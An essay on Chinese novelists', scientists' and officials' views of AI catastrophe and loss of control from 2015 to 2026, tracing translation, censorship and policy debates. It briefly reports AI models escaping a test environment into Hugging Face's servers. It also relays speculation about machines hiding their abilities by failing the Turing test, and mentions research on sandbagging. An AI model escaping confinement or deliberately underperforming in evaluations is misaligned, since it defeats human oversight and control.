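# Chinese science fiction, public intellectuals and attitudes to AI catastrophe, 2015 to 2026

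## What AI catastrophe means in Chinese debate, and who speaks with what authority

Since about 2015, Chinese novelists, scientists, philosophers and journalists have argued in public over whether artificial intelligence could escape human control or end humanity. They have borrowed much from the Western debate, but they argue under a one-party state that supervises the press. Two texts from autumn 2026 suggest the range of views. In October the novelist Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, told the People's Daily that AI points to a future for Earth's civilisation which "may not belong to humans" and will still have meaning (*A conversation with Liu Cixin*, People's Daily Online, English version, 2026). On 16 November Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, that AI could come to threaten human survival. Both the People's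 Daily and Qiushi (求是), the theory journal that published the essay, belong to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

Neither text shows what the Party thinks, let alone what the public believes. The decade of debate behind them raises three questions: what Chinese writers, scientists and officials said about AI catastrophe, how their views compare with Western ones, and whether any of this affected government documents or international AI safety talks. Answering any of these requires some care about what the terms mean and how much authority each speaker has.

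### The terms

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on a civilisational scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The Chinese term for it, 生存风险, literally means "survival risk". Yu Huashen (余华莘, 2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on Sina Finance, takes the definition from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which did much to spread the concept in English. Qing Yuan did not use the technical term. The phrase in Qiushi is a threat to "human survival" (人类生存), ordinary Chinese that a reader need not connect with Oxford philosophy.

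Chinese officials more often write of loss of control (失控, *shikong*), a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term does not imply extinction, and Chinese authors apply it to events of very different size. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken out of an isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) called this a loss of control in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website that also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control of AI completely. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, the science writer Fang Shimin (2026) thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to exterminate humanity have read too much science fiction, but that an AI which rewrites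 itself without human input could well get out of control and cause a major disaster.

Strong AI (强人工智能) is AI with human-level general ability. Some Chinese authors also require consciousness, so anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious may conclude that strong AI and its dangers will never arrive. Even careful authors switch between these senses. In 2021 the computer scientists Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun and five colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, the nearest English equivalent of strong AI, and named "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one source of danger. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* on Logogram points out that consciousness seems to mean the human ability to learn from a few examples in one part of that paper, and what lets a system evade its controllers in another.

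Superintelligence (超级智能) is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the English word has also had a much weaker sense, because President Trump began calling AI in general "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same change in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to write a statutory definition, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). American and Chinese statements about "super intelligence" from that autumn may therefore refer only to ordinary AI such as chatbots.

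An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability as AI systems improve AI systems. Yu translates it as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb exploding, and describes automated researchers who compress ten years of progress into one or less. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, in which 爆发 can also mean an eruption or outbreak. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", a surge in the technology that doesn't imply self-improving machines. The context favours the stronger reading, because Qing Yuan mentions the burst right next to AI developing goals that differ from human expectations.

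### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, and security, in the sense of protection against attack or political disorder. A translator into English has to choose between them, and the choice can change what a document appears to be about. Gao and Huang's 2021 paper has "Security Risks" in its English title, though its subject is what English-speaking researchers call AI safety. The opposite mistake, in which a foreign reader finds "AI safety" in a text mostly about censorship, does more damage.

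For years the political sense of *anquan* prevailed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, told Alex Colville for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) that when Party officials spoke of *anquan* in AI, they mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began demanding "safety/security evaluations" of algorithms in its first AI rules to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights.

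Sheehan (2024) argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word *anquan* has since taken on a further meaning, closer to the Western one. The evidence includes a clause from the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of the Party leadership. In the official translation, the leaders call on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Neither wording shows which meaning of *anquan* the drafters intended, so Sheehan looked at where the clause appears. It sits in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while generated content comes up in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, though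 it remained unclear exactly which threats from AI they meant.

Colville doubts that Chinese and Western thinking have converged, and explained why in 2025 for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. That March the Cyberspace Administration had issued standards for testing chatbots. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly, and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to these standards, so Colville thinks the pledge should be interpreted in light of them. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural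 exchange programmes. Two recommended none and praised government policy instead.

Sheehan's evidence comes from Party decisions and scientists' statements, while Colville's comes from the tests that a model must pass before a company can launch it in China. Both senses of *anquan* are in use, sometimes in the same paragraph. Qing Yuan groups deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and a threat to human survival together as *anquan* risks, and later objects to countries that stretch the idea of "national *anquan*" to justify export controls. In 2024 Sheehan thought that deepfakes fell outside the newer meaning. The number of times *anquan* appears in Chinese AI documents is therefore a poor measure of fear of catastrophe. A reader has to check the surrounding text, as Sheehan did with the plenum clause.

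### Whose words count

Chinese political texts are ranked, and the same sentence has more authority in a higher-ranked text. In September 2021 an expert committee attached to the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan classes that document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi Jinping put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles for the rest of the world, making them a position of the top leadership.

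Qiushi and the People's Daily rank just below such statements in authority. Both speak to officials on the Central Committee's behalf, but they also print pieces that commit nobody to a position. Liu's interview ran on page six of the People's Daily, in a feature on the science in science fiction (Chen Yuanyuan 陈圆圆, 2026, *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣*). It shows little more than that editors found the opinion printable. Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi counts for more. Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, though jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. Eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage word for word, so it was hardly a mistake. Zhong Yan's commentary on the OpenAI incident appeared only on the website, which has less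 standing than the printed journal.

The Global Times, a tabloid in the People's Daily group, ranks lower still and publishes far more about AI doom, much of it repeated from other outlets. In September 2026 it summarised an American news report about three researchers at the AI company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The website of another Party newspaper reposted the story, which David Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Reporting these fears does not mean endorsing them. Two days after Liu's interview, Chen Xi (2026) retold it for the Global Times's culture pages in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*. The coverage in the People's Daily, the Global Times and the English edition therefore all comes from one interview.

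Ministries can issue legally binding rules, unlike the Party press. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, requires developers to register with it before launching a model. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring an essay in Qiushi, however senior the journal. A spokesperson's remark or an expert committee's principles are not binding either, even when they come from the same ministry as a regulation.

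Sheehan finds that senior academics in China have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and because company executives are less eager, or less able, to lead public debate. Academicians, the members of the two national academies, hold the country's highest academic title. Heads of state-backed laboratories have comparable access. In 2018 Gao Wen gave the study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, has received a personal letter from Xi. It is harder to establish whether their warnings about AI reach the leadership, and Sheehan grants that outsiders have to infer this.

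A novelist like Liu Cixin has an audience but no official post, though he does get official platforms. In March 2026 a state institute for popular science put him on a panel with a physicist, an investor and the founder of the security company 360, and the opening question was whether AI will make humans obsolete. In the transcript, *现实的引力与想象的边界* (Mi Lei, Liu Cixin and colleagues, 2026), Liu answers that people are handing over minor tasks first and that AI may go on to take over most of their work. The panel shows who gets invited to talk about the future, but it does not make Liu an adviser. Public accounts on WeChat, the messaging app through which many Chinese readers get their news, carry the least authority in themselves. Anyone from a student to a ministry can run one, so an article's authority depends on who owns the account, and a viral post is at best a sign of what some readers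 wanted to share.

### Reading under censorship

All of these people know that censors may read their work. According to Logogram, experienced public figures generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent person may occasionally repeat a message on instruction. On questions where the leadership has not yet taken a clear position, intellectuals can speak fairly freely, and what they say gives some indication of what they think.

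Once Xi had said that AI must stay under human control, a scientist's agreement was almost no evidence of what that scientist believed. A scientist's silence is also weak evidence, whether of concern or of its absence. Huang Tiejun wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, well before there was an official line to follow. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. The request fit poorly with the government's aim of catching up with the United States, so his signature is better evidence of conviction.

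Some foreign readers suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are staged for their benefit. Logogram thinks this unlikely, since most of the statements come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. In some cases, it is more plausible that the speaker wants to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists.

Platforms also face pressure. Sheehan describes the Cyberspace Administration as constantly telling internet companies how to handle events that worry the regulator. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that the Party is increasingly worried about people worrying that AI will take their jobs. Chinese social media therefore shows a filtered sample of opinion, and nobody outside the system can say how heavily talk of catastrophe is filtered.

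Translation also affects which views reach English readers. In the Chinese interview, Liu added that if AI passes the point of rapidly outstripping humans while people stay as they are, humans will first have to face the question of their own survival. The People's Daily's English version omits this, perhaps only for length, so Liu seems more optimistic to those who read only the English.

### How expert ideas reach policy

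*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces each provision of finished Chinese AI regulations back to its origins through what Sheehan calls a "policy funnel". First, journalists, scholars or Party officials notice a problem. Think tanks, notably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, then develop proposals. Companies lobby over the wording, and Party ideology and foreign debates shape what seems sensible. The ministries then write the text, led by the Cyberspace Administration, with the science ministry also important. Finally, technical standards bodies specify what compliance means, often with company engineers taking part.

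People outside government have influenced China's AI regulations. Academics and journalists documented how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous work, and regulators added protections for workers to the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. When face-swap videos alarmed the public, regulators asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to government to explore remedies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, got the word "deepfakes", which had acquired bad connotations, replaced with "deep synthesis", which became part of the title of the resulting regulation. People from different professions also work together on more speculative risks. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng, Chen Danni et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on risk in the age of superintelligence, lists among its contributors philosophers,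 a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a member of the state institute for electronics standards.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which leaders lean towards control or growth depending on how they judge China's technology and economy, so a warning that gets a hearing one year may get none the next. In the cases Sheehan traced, reporters could point to existing problems, such as couriers' accidents and face-swap videos. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so pressure to act on the risk has to come mainly from people with enough standing to be believed in advance, such as Gao and Yao.

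## 2015 to 2017: Foreign warnings, AlphaGo and the first Chinese argument over AI extinction

Foreigners were the first people with enough standing to make Chinese readers take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. Between 2015 and 2017, translators, newspapers and conference organisers introduced China to warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with the forecasts of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Chinese academics began to argue over them in print.

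### How the warnings arrived

Kurzweil, unlike the others, welcomed the prospect. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that around 2045 machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence, technology will accelerate almost without limit, and people will merge with machines and escape death. The Chinese edition carried the date on its cover.

In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay that drew on Kurzweil and on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine far cleverer than people could wipe them out. By February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat, with a title that described it as the strongest case yet made for the singularity. Urban concluded that the arrival of a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god landing on Earth, and that people could only ask whether the god would be kind. One anonymous user of the programmers'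 forum V2EX reread the essay after the Go program AlphaGo won its match in 2016, and wrote that it was scary to death each time.

William Wang (王威廉, 2015), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, answered the essay in *奇点理论*, a magazine column that asks whether the singularity is science or junk science. Wang objected that Kurzweil's theory had no rigorous mathematics, measurable test or repeatable experiment, and that Kurzweil sold longevity supplements to admirers who hoped to reach 2045. Wang saw no need at all to worry about danger, because speech recognition still failed on children, old people and strong regional accents, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic or planning. This was a fair picture of AI in 2015, but it answered only Kurzweil. Wang never mentioned Bostrom, whom Urban's reading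 list recommends as the most rigorous author on the dangers. Bostrom asks what a superintelligence would do if somebody built one, and that does not depend on how well speech recognition worked in 2015.

Bostrom's name also reached China through business. On 29 March 2015 Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, hosted Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and executives on the island of Hainan. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard. He wanted "vastly more effort" spent on AI safety than on advancing AI, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a post by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gates agreed and said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, as Bostrom's own institute, FHI, reported.

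China Daily's report, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu Zheng, 2015), gives a weaker version of Musk's remarks. It quotes him as saying that "we should promote the safety of artificial intelligence", in English that reads like a translation back from Chinese, and leaves out his demand to put safety ahead of progress. Li, the host, also had other priorities: the South China Morning Post reported that in the same month he was asking the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, to back a national AI project called "China Brain".

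Some of the translated articles were reassuring. A few days before Boao, Fortune's Chinese site ran Erik Sherman (2015), *放一百个心，机器人不会反攻人类* ("Rest easy, robots will not turn on people"). In it, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research says people are unlikely to lose control of AI because they will be proactive about how they use it.

### "Is AI humanity's Terminator?"

On 17 April 2015 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao published an article by Liu Liyuan (刘力源, 2015), *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？*, which asked Chinese scholars whether AI is humanity's "Terminator". Later that year *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报), a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, reprinted the article in a special issue for the World Robot Conference, under a milder title about whether intelligent robots will surpass humans.

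Liu Liyuan sorts worries about AI into three layers. The first is that people will misuse the technology or that its defects will cause harm. The second, a philosophical worry, is that people will leave every decision to computers and lose their role as decision-makers, and with it the meaning of their lives. The third and most frightening is that AI will turn bad and its consciousness will drive it to harm people, as in the *Terminator* films.

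Bostrom and Hawking worry about a capable system whose goals conflict with human ones, whether or not it is conscious. Liu Liyuan's version, like the stricter Chinese definitions of strong AI, includes consciousness, so anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious can dismiss the danger. The Fudan University sociologist Yu Hai raised this objection in July 2017, when he was asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim, made in Beijing that month, that inorganic beings would bring the organic ones to an end. In the exchange, printed in Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu replied that the claim fails unless the machines have consciousness.

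Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian who headed the institute for the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, took the third layer seriously. Jiang came to it partly through fiction, having just translated a selection of science fiction stories from the journal *Nature* with Mu Yunqiu. About ten of the stories were about AI, and most of those ended badly.

Jiang first argued against the common view that AI cannot surpass people because it imitates them. He said that no theorem proves a creation can't surpass its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He granted that AI was still very far from human ability, but argued that nobody can foresee a technical breakthrough, so one might come soon. He thought moving from weak to strong AI might take decades, while forecasts for moving from strong AI to superintelligence ranged from two to 30 years. In his view,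 people would begin to lose control with strong AI and lose it completely with superintelligence.

Jiang thought that people might not notice until too late if a program began making its own rules. He had a program on his computer that learned board-game tactics from strong players' games on the internet, and he was winning fewer than one game in five against it. Then he found an old Ming dynasty opening that was missing from the online databases, and his win rate rose to 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that made the program learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang said it would be frightening if the program ever produced such a rule by itself, though he admitted that he had no example of this. He suggested that rebellious machines might even help to hide it by agreeing never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation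 that it is human, so as not to put people on their guard.

His third argument was that the size of a robot's body need not limit its intelligence. The novelist Isaac Asimov had supposed that a human-sized robot could only be so intelligent, because there is a limit to how small its computer can get. Jiang pointed out that a robot connected to the internet escapes this limit. A system that runs on the network needs no body of its own, since it can control thousands of computers and order the parts for any machine it needs. His examples were the Hollywood film *Eagle Eye* and television series *Person of Interest*.

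Two of the people Liu Liyuan interviewed replied. Li Jie (李杰), who ran a research centre on machine maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, accepted that AI can learn, but only inside its program. Li argued that software doesn't think, that a person must have written it, and that inspiration is immaterial and nobody can program it. Li thought a machine might beat one person at a task, but was unlikely to beat the combined intelligence of a society.

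Chen Zifu (陈自富), a doctoral student in Jiang's field who had trained in computing, argued that human knowledge is bound up with emotion and will (知、情、意), and that whether something counts as right often depends on religion or social background. He thought no algorithm could easily reproduce this. Liu Liyuan supports the point with the idea of embodiment, that people learn much of what they know by moving through the world with a body. Even walking on two legs draws on millions of years of evolution. On this view, such knowledge is beyond digital computers because it resists formal description. Chen also noted that scientists could not yet explain a worm with 302 neurons, let alone a brain with 100 billion. He expected it to take decades, perhaps a century, to understand most of how the brain works.

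### How the arguments have aged

Li Jie's point about software became outdated fastest. Within a year, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with moves that nobody had written, having learned from records of past games and from games against itself. Li was partly right, because people still choose what a system trains on and what counts as success, but Hawking's worry was that people do not know how to make this choice safely. Language models now also write a good deal of software. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2025) treats AI's change from tool to agent as a break with what came before.

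The argument from body, emotion and society has held up in part. Robots gained physical skill much more slowly than computers gained fluency. But the supposed limit on digital computers was in the wrong place. People write down far more of their everyday knowledge than anyone in this debate allowed for, and language models learn from that writing. In 2017 Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan, told a Shanghai audience that a computer would certainly break down if given, in plain words, the old school puzzle of how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. Any current chatbot answers that there are five of each.

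Chen's timetable assumed that engineers would have to understand the brain before they could match it, but they went ahead without understanding it. However, he also said that human knowledge is a jumble of conflicting values and that nobody can control which values an AI will form from it, and that remark has aged very well.

Jiang's arguments are harder to judge. The one about theorems was sound, but it shows only that machines could surpass people. The one about the internet no longer has to rely on Hollywood films, now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. No one has found machines conspiring to fail the Turing test, and the story that they might do so assumes the secret hostility it is meant to reveal. The underlying problem turned out to be real, however. AI safety researchers now test whether models deliberately do badly in evaluations, and call the behaviour sandbagging.

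### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Go is a Chinese game at least 2,500 years old, and was one of the four arts that scholars in ancient China had to master. Google put the number of people in China who watched the match online at 60 million. In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee (2018), a computer scientist who runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, puts the Chinese audience for the five games at more than 280 million. He doesn't explain who counts as a viewer, so his figure may include television.

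China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) came out three days after the last game. Its author, Yang Feng, taught automation at Northwestern Polytechnical University. Yang mentions a worldwide debate on whether AI threatens humankind, then explains how neural networks adjust their parameters. Apart from its headline, the article doesn't argue that AI is safe. Yang ends by hoping the victory will interest more people in AI research.

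On 24 March, nine days after AlphaGo's final win, the Boao Forum held a televised debate on robots, hosted by an anchor from the state broadcaster CCTV. Four of the six panellists expected AI to defeat human intelligence by 2045 or sooner, and four thought machines could become conscious, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Hon Hsiao-Wuen of Microsoft and Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou, disagreed. They said that the real world is full of badly defined questions and that people set a computer's goals and rules. Li Jie had given the same reply. Most of the panel came from technology companies, and nobody treated a machine smarter than people as a reason to stop developing AI. All six agreed that people shouldn't see AI as a competitor.

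In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese world number one, in Wuzhen near Shanghai, and won all three games. This time few people in China could watch. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* quotes a censorship notice, published by the website China Digital Times, that banned all livestreams of the match, including live text commentary. Joe McDonald (2017) of the Associated Press found no television coverage and only brief news reports that left out Google's name, but a Reuters report in Fortune (2017) describes wide coverage in local media and on social media. Fans complained bitterly on Weibo, a Twitter-like site.

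None of this suggests that the censors feared a panic about AI. They more likely objected to Google, whose main services China had long blocked and whose logos were visible throughout the broadcast, as the news agency AFP noted in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017).

Ke said that AlphaGo now played "like a god of Go", and people online called him a hero, according to Sixth Tone (2017). Qian Jianlun, a Go teacher in Wuzhen, had feared for the game after Lee Sedol's defeat. A year later he was thinking about how AI could help his pupils, and as many as 120 students were coming to a Tsinghua University machine learning course with 60 places (MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*). Kai-Fu Lee calls the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into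 the space race. Investors put large sums into AI, and the government published a national AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. AlphaGo made AI seem powerful, and the main response in China was to want to use and develop it. Lee is an investor in the boom he describes, but Qian's interest in AI and the crowded Tsinghua course support the same conclusion.

### Hawking in Beijing

On 27 April 2017, about a month before Ke's match, Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing with a long speech by video. He said AI might become the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He warned that it could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back, and that it could develop a will that conflicts with theirs. He called the existing tools for controlling AI inadequate. A finance portal, a games site and the science outlet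 知识分子 (2017) published the speech in English and Chinese, with 知识分子 using the title *霍金最新演讲*.

In his 2017 speech, Hawking said that AI could "conceivably" destroy humanity, but the translation published in 知识分子 has 很可能, "very likely". The English transcript has "days topic" where he evidently said "dystopic", so the translator wrote a question about whether "such topics" might come true nowadays. The translator rendered "loss of control" as 失控 and "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆发, the wording that Qing Yuan used in Qiushi nine years later, so Chinese readers already had the vocabulary of the 2026 debate in 2017.

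The conference had collected questions from prominent Chinese guests and Weibo users. Kai-Fu Lee asked how to restrain internet giants that hoard users' data. The chief executive of a mobile software company asked whether the soul might be a form of quantum. Only Hu Haiquan, a pop musician and investor, asked about extinction, specifically about dangers other than asteroids. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, but not AI.

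Lee responded to Hawking on stage at the conference, saying that AI might one day destroy humanity but that this was still far off at the current level of technology, according to CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). He raised four more immediate issues: the wealth that AI could create for the poor, misconduct by companies that own the best AI and data, what people would do in 10 to 15 years if AI took half of all jobs, and what AI developers should regard as their mission.

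In June Lee made the case to Americans in a New York Times opinion piece, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that today's AI uses a huge amount of information about one domain, such as loan repayments, to make decisions in it. He described AI as a tool rather than a rival intelligence, but said such tools can take over a great many jobs and enrich the few companies and countries that own them. He found the question of whether AI might come to control people interesting but not pressing, because it concerned situations that "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever" (Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI* reproduces the passage).

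Lee's argument is strong on jobs, because a machine doesn't need general intelligence to replace a loan officer. His deadline of 10 to 15 years falls between 2027 and 2032. His reason for putting off concern about the larger danger was much weaker, because it depended on AI remaining a set of separate tools for separate domains. General-purpose language models made that description out of date within six years.

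### "AI threat theory"

By the summer of 2017 the Chinese press was calling such warnings 人工智能威胁论, "AI threat theory". It is unclear who coined the phrase, which doesn't appear in Liu Liyuan's 2015 article. It has the same form as 中国威胁论, "China threat theory", which Chinese officials and newspapers use to dismiss foreign claims that China's rise is dangerous, so the phrase itself sounds sceptical.

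It also covered very different fears. Zhu Yehua (祝叶华, 2017) surveyed the debate for *Science and Technology Review* in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, whose title refers to two extreme views on whether AI threatens humanity. On one side, Zhu wrongly presents Musk and Hawking as steadfast opponents of AI's development. Musk had told the Boao audience he did not oppose it, and Hawking called himself an optimist at heart. Zhu quotes Hawking on middle-class unemployment rather than extinction, then describes Lee as having widened the threat from jobs to the global balance of power.

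Three experts thought the alarm was premature. John Cioffi, an American pioneer of broadband, told a Chinese internet conference that month that nobody yet needed to worry about "AI threat theory". Deng Zhidong (邓志东), a computer scientist at Tsinghua, had said in 2016 that AlphaGo won through the accumulated data of tens of millions of games, and that such victories in narrow fields were no evidence that machines were surpassing human intelligence. Wang Feiyue (王飞跃) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described AI as a new kind of tool. He thought workers would change roles and people would still be needed to monitor the machines.

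Deng, Hawking and Wang could all have been right, because Deng was talking about the AI of 2016, Hawking about AI that did not exist yet, and Wang about employment. The label "AI threat theory" remained in use after Hawking died in March 2018. That month the Global Times website reposted an essay from the business site Huxiu, *霍金“人工智能威胁论”是未雨绸缪还是危言耸听？* (2018), about whether his theory was foresight or alarmism. Most of the essay is about productivity statistics and jobs, and it leaves the question open until 2048.

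### Jiang against the scientists

The sharpest exchange of these years took place in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, before more than 300 people. Jiang Xiaoyuan debated Wei Hui and Lin Longnian (林龙年), a brain scientist at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai chaired. Wenhui Bao printed the debate ten days later as *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017).

Jiang now argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without rebelling. He said AI experts promise that new jobs will replace the old ones, but also that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of all jobs, and he asked whether the 90 per cent included the new ones. Mass unemployment, he argued, would make society irreversibly unstable, and AI might end up destroying humanity that way. He also distrusted the idea of merging with machines, which Kurzweil had presented as a happy outcome. If engineers can implant memories, Jiang said, people may no longer know who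 they are, and merging would just be a gentle way of wiping them out.

Lin put the odds of people destroying the machines, or the machines destroying people, at 50 per cent each. Jiang asked why anyone should build them at all, and compared AI to a tiger cub. He said people point out that the cub is still small and a long way from eating anyone, when they ought to decide whether to keep a tiger before they start raising it. Wei conceded that scientists understood the hazards poorly and would carry on regardless, because while a risk is small or still controllable they think mostly about whether a thing can be done. He proposed that researchers stop short of human consciousness, under a law like the ones on cloning. Lin thought conscious robots would be a major direction of research and that every country would put money into it.

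Lin's main reply was that if China stopped, American and British scientists would press on, and China would again be backward and beaten by others, as it had been a century before. Jiang gave way on this point. He recalled that Einstein had urged Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and later signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. In a new book, Jiang had sorted contested technologies into those with no need to exist and those that China had no choice but to develop for now, and he put AI in the second group. This largely undid his proposal to stop dangerous technologies at their source. He said that if China had to build military AI, it should do so in the spirit in which it had built its own nuclear bombs and satellite.

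## 2015 to 2022: Chinese fiction about intelligent machines before ChatGPT

Jiang Xiaoyuan took some of his fear of AI from science fiction, but the films and series he cited were American. Between 2015 and 2022, Chinese science fiction gained a world audience and state patronage. Its most famous idea is Liu Cixin's "dark forest", a theory of why civilisations that cannot trust one another destroy one another. Liu devised the theory for aliens, though it seems to fit the debate about AI. In Chinese stories about AI, the machines comfort depressed people, keep house or tell lies on a king's orders, and they rarely threaten to wipe anyone out.

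### The Hugo Award and the state

Officials had not always liked the genre. Zhan Ling's history of science fiction in the early 1980s, *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (詹玲, 2014), describes a boom that collapsed when the Party began a campaign against "spiritual pollution" in 1983. According to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence also began in 1981 to support efforts to separate AI from pseudoscience and science fiction.

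In 2010 the young writer Fei Dao (飛氘) told a conference that science fiction was like a lonely force lying in ambush, which might one day charge out and change everything or might die unnoticed. Song Mingwei (宋明煒, 2016) quotes the remark at the start of *再現「不可見」之物*, an essay on the "new wave" of Chinese science fiction, which depicted things that mainstream literature left invisible. Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy had sold at least 400,000 copies by early 2013, and Ballentine (2014), in *Liu Cixin's Wandering Path to Apocalyptic Transcendence*, thinks this greatly understates its readership, because many people read the books online. In 2015 *The Three-Body Problem* won the Hugo Award for best novel, the first Hugo for an Asian author (Ma, *Chinese Science Fiction in the Arabic World*). Hao Jingfang (郝景芳) won a Hugo the next year for the novelette "Folding Beijing". The American novelist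 Ken Liu translated both works.

The state soon took an interest. The China Association for Science and Technology, the official body for popularising science, held the first China Science Fiction Convention in 2016. In 2019 *The Wandering Earth*, a film based on a story by Liu, earned more than 4.6 billion yuan. In 2020 the China Film Administration and the association issued ten measures to promote science fiction films, offering help with scripts, special effects and scientific advice, and asking filmmakers to follow Xi Jinping Thought and express Chinese values. The 2026 convention included a forum on science fiction industry parks, where the organisers published indicators for evaluating them (Huang Juan, Shi Jiale and Jin Mengyao, in *机遇、困境与模式*, report on the day).

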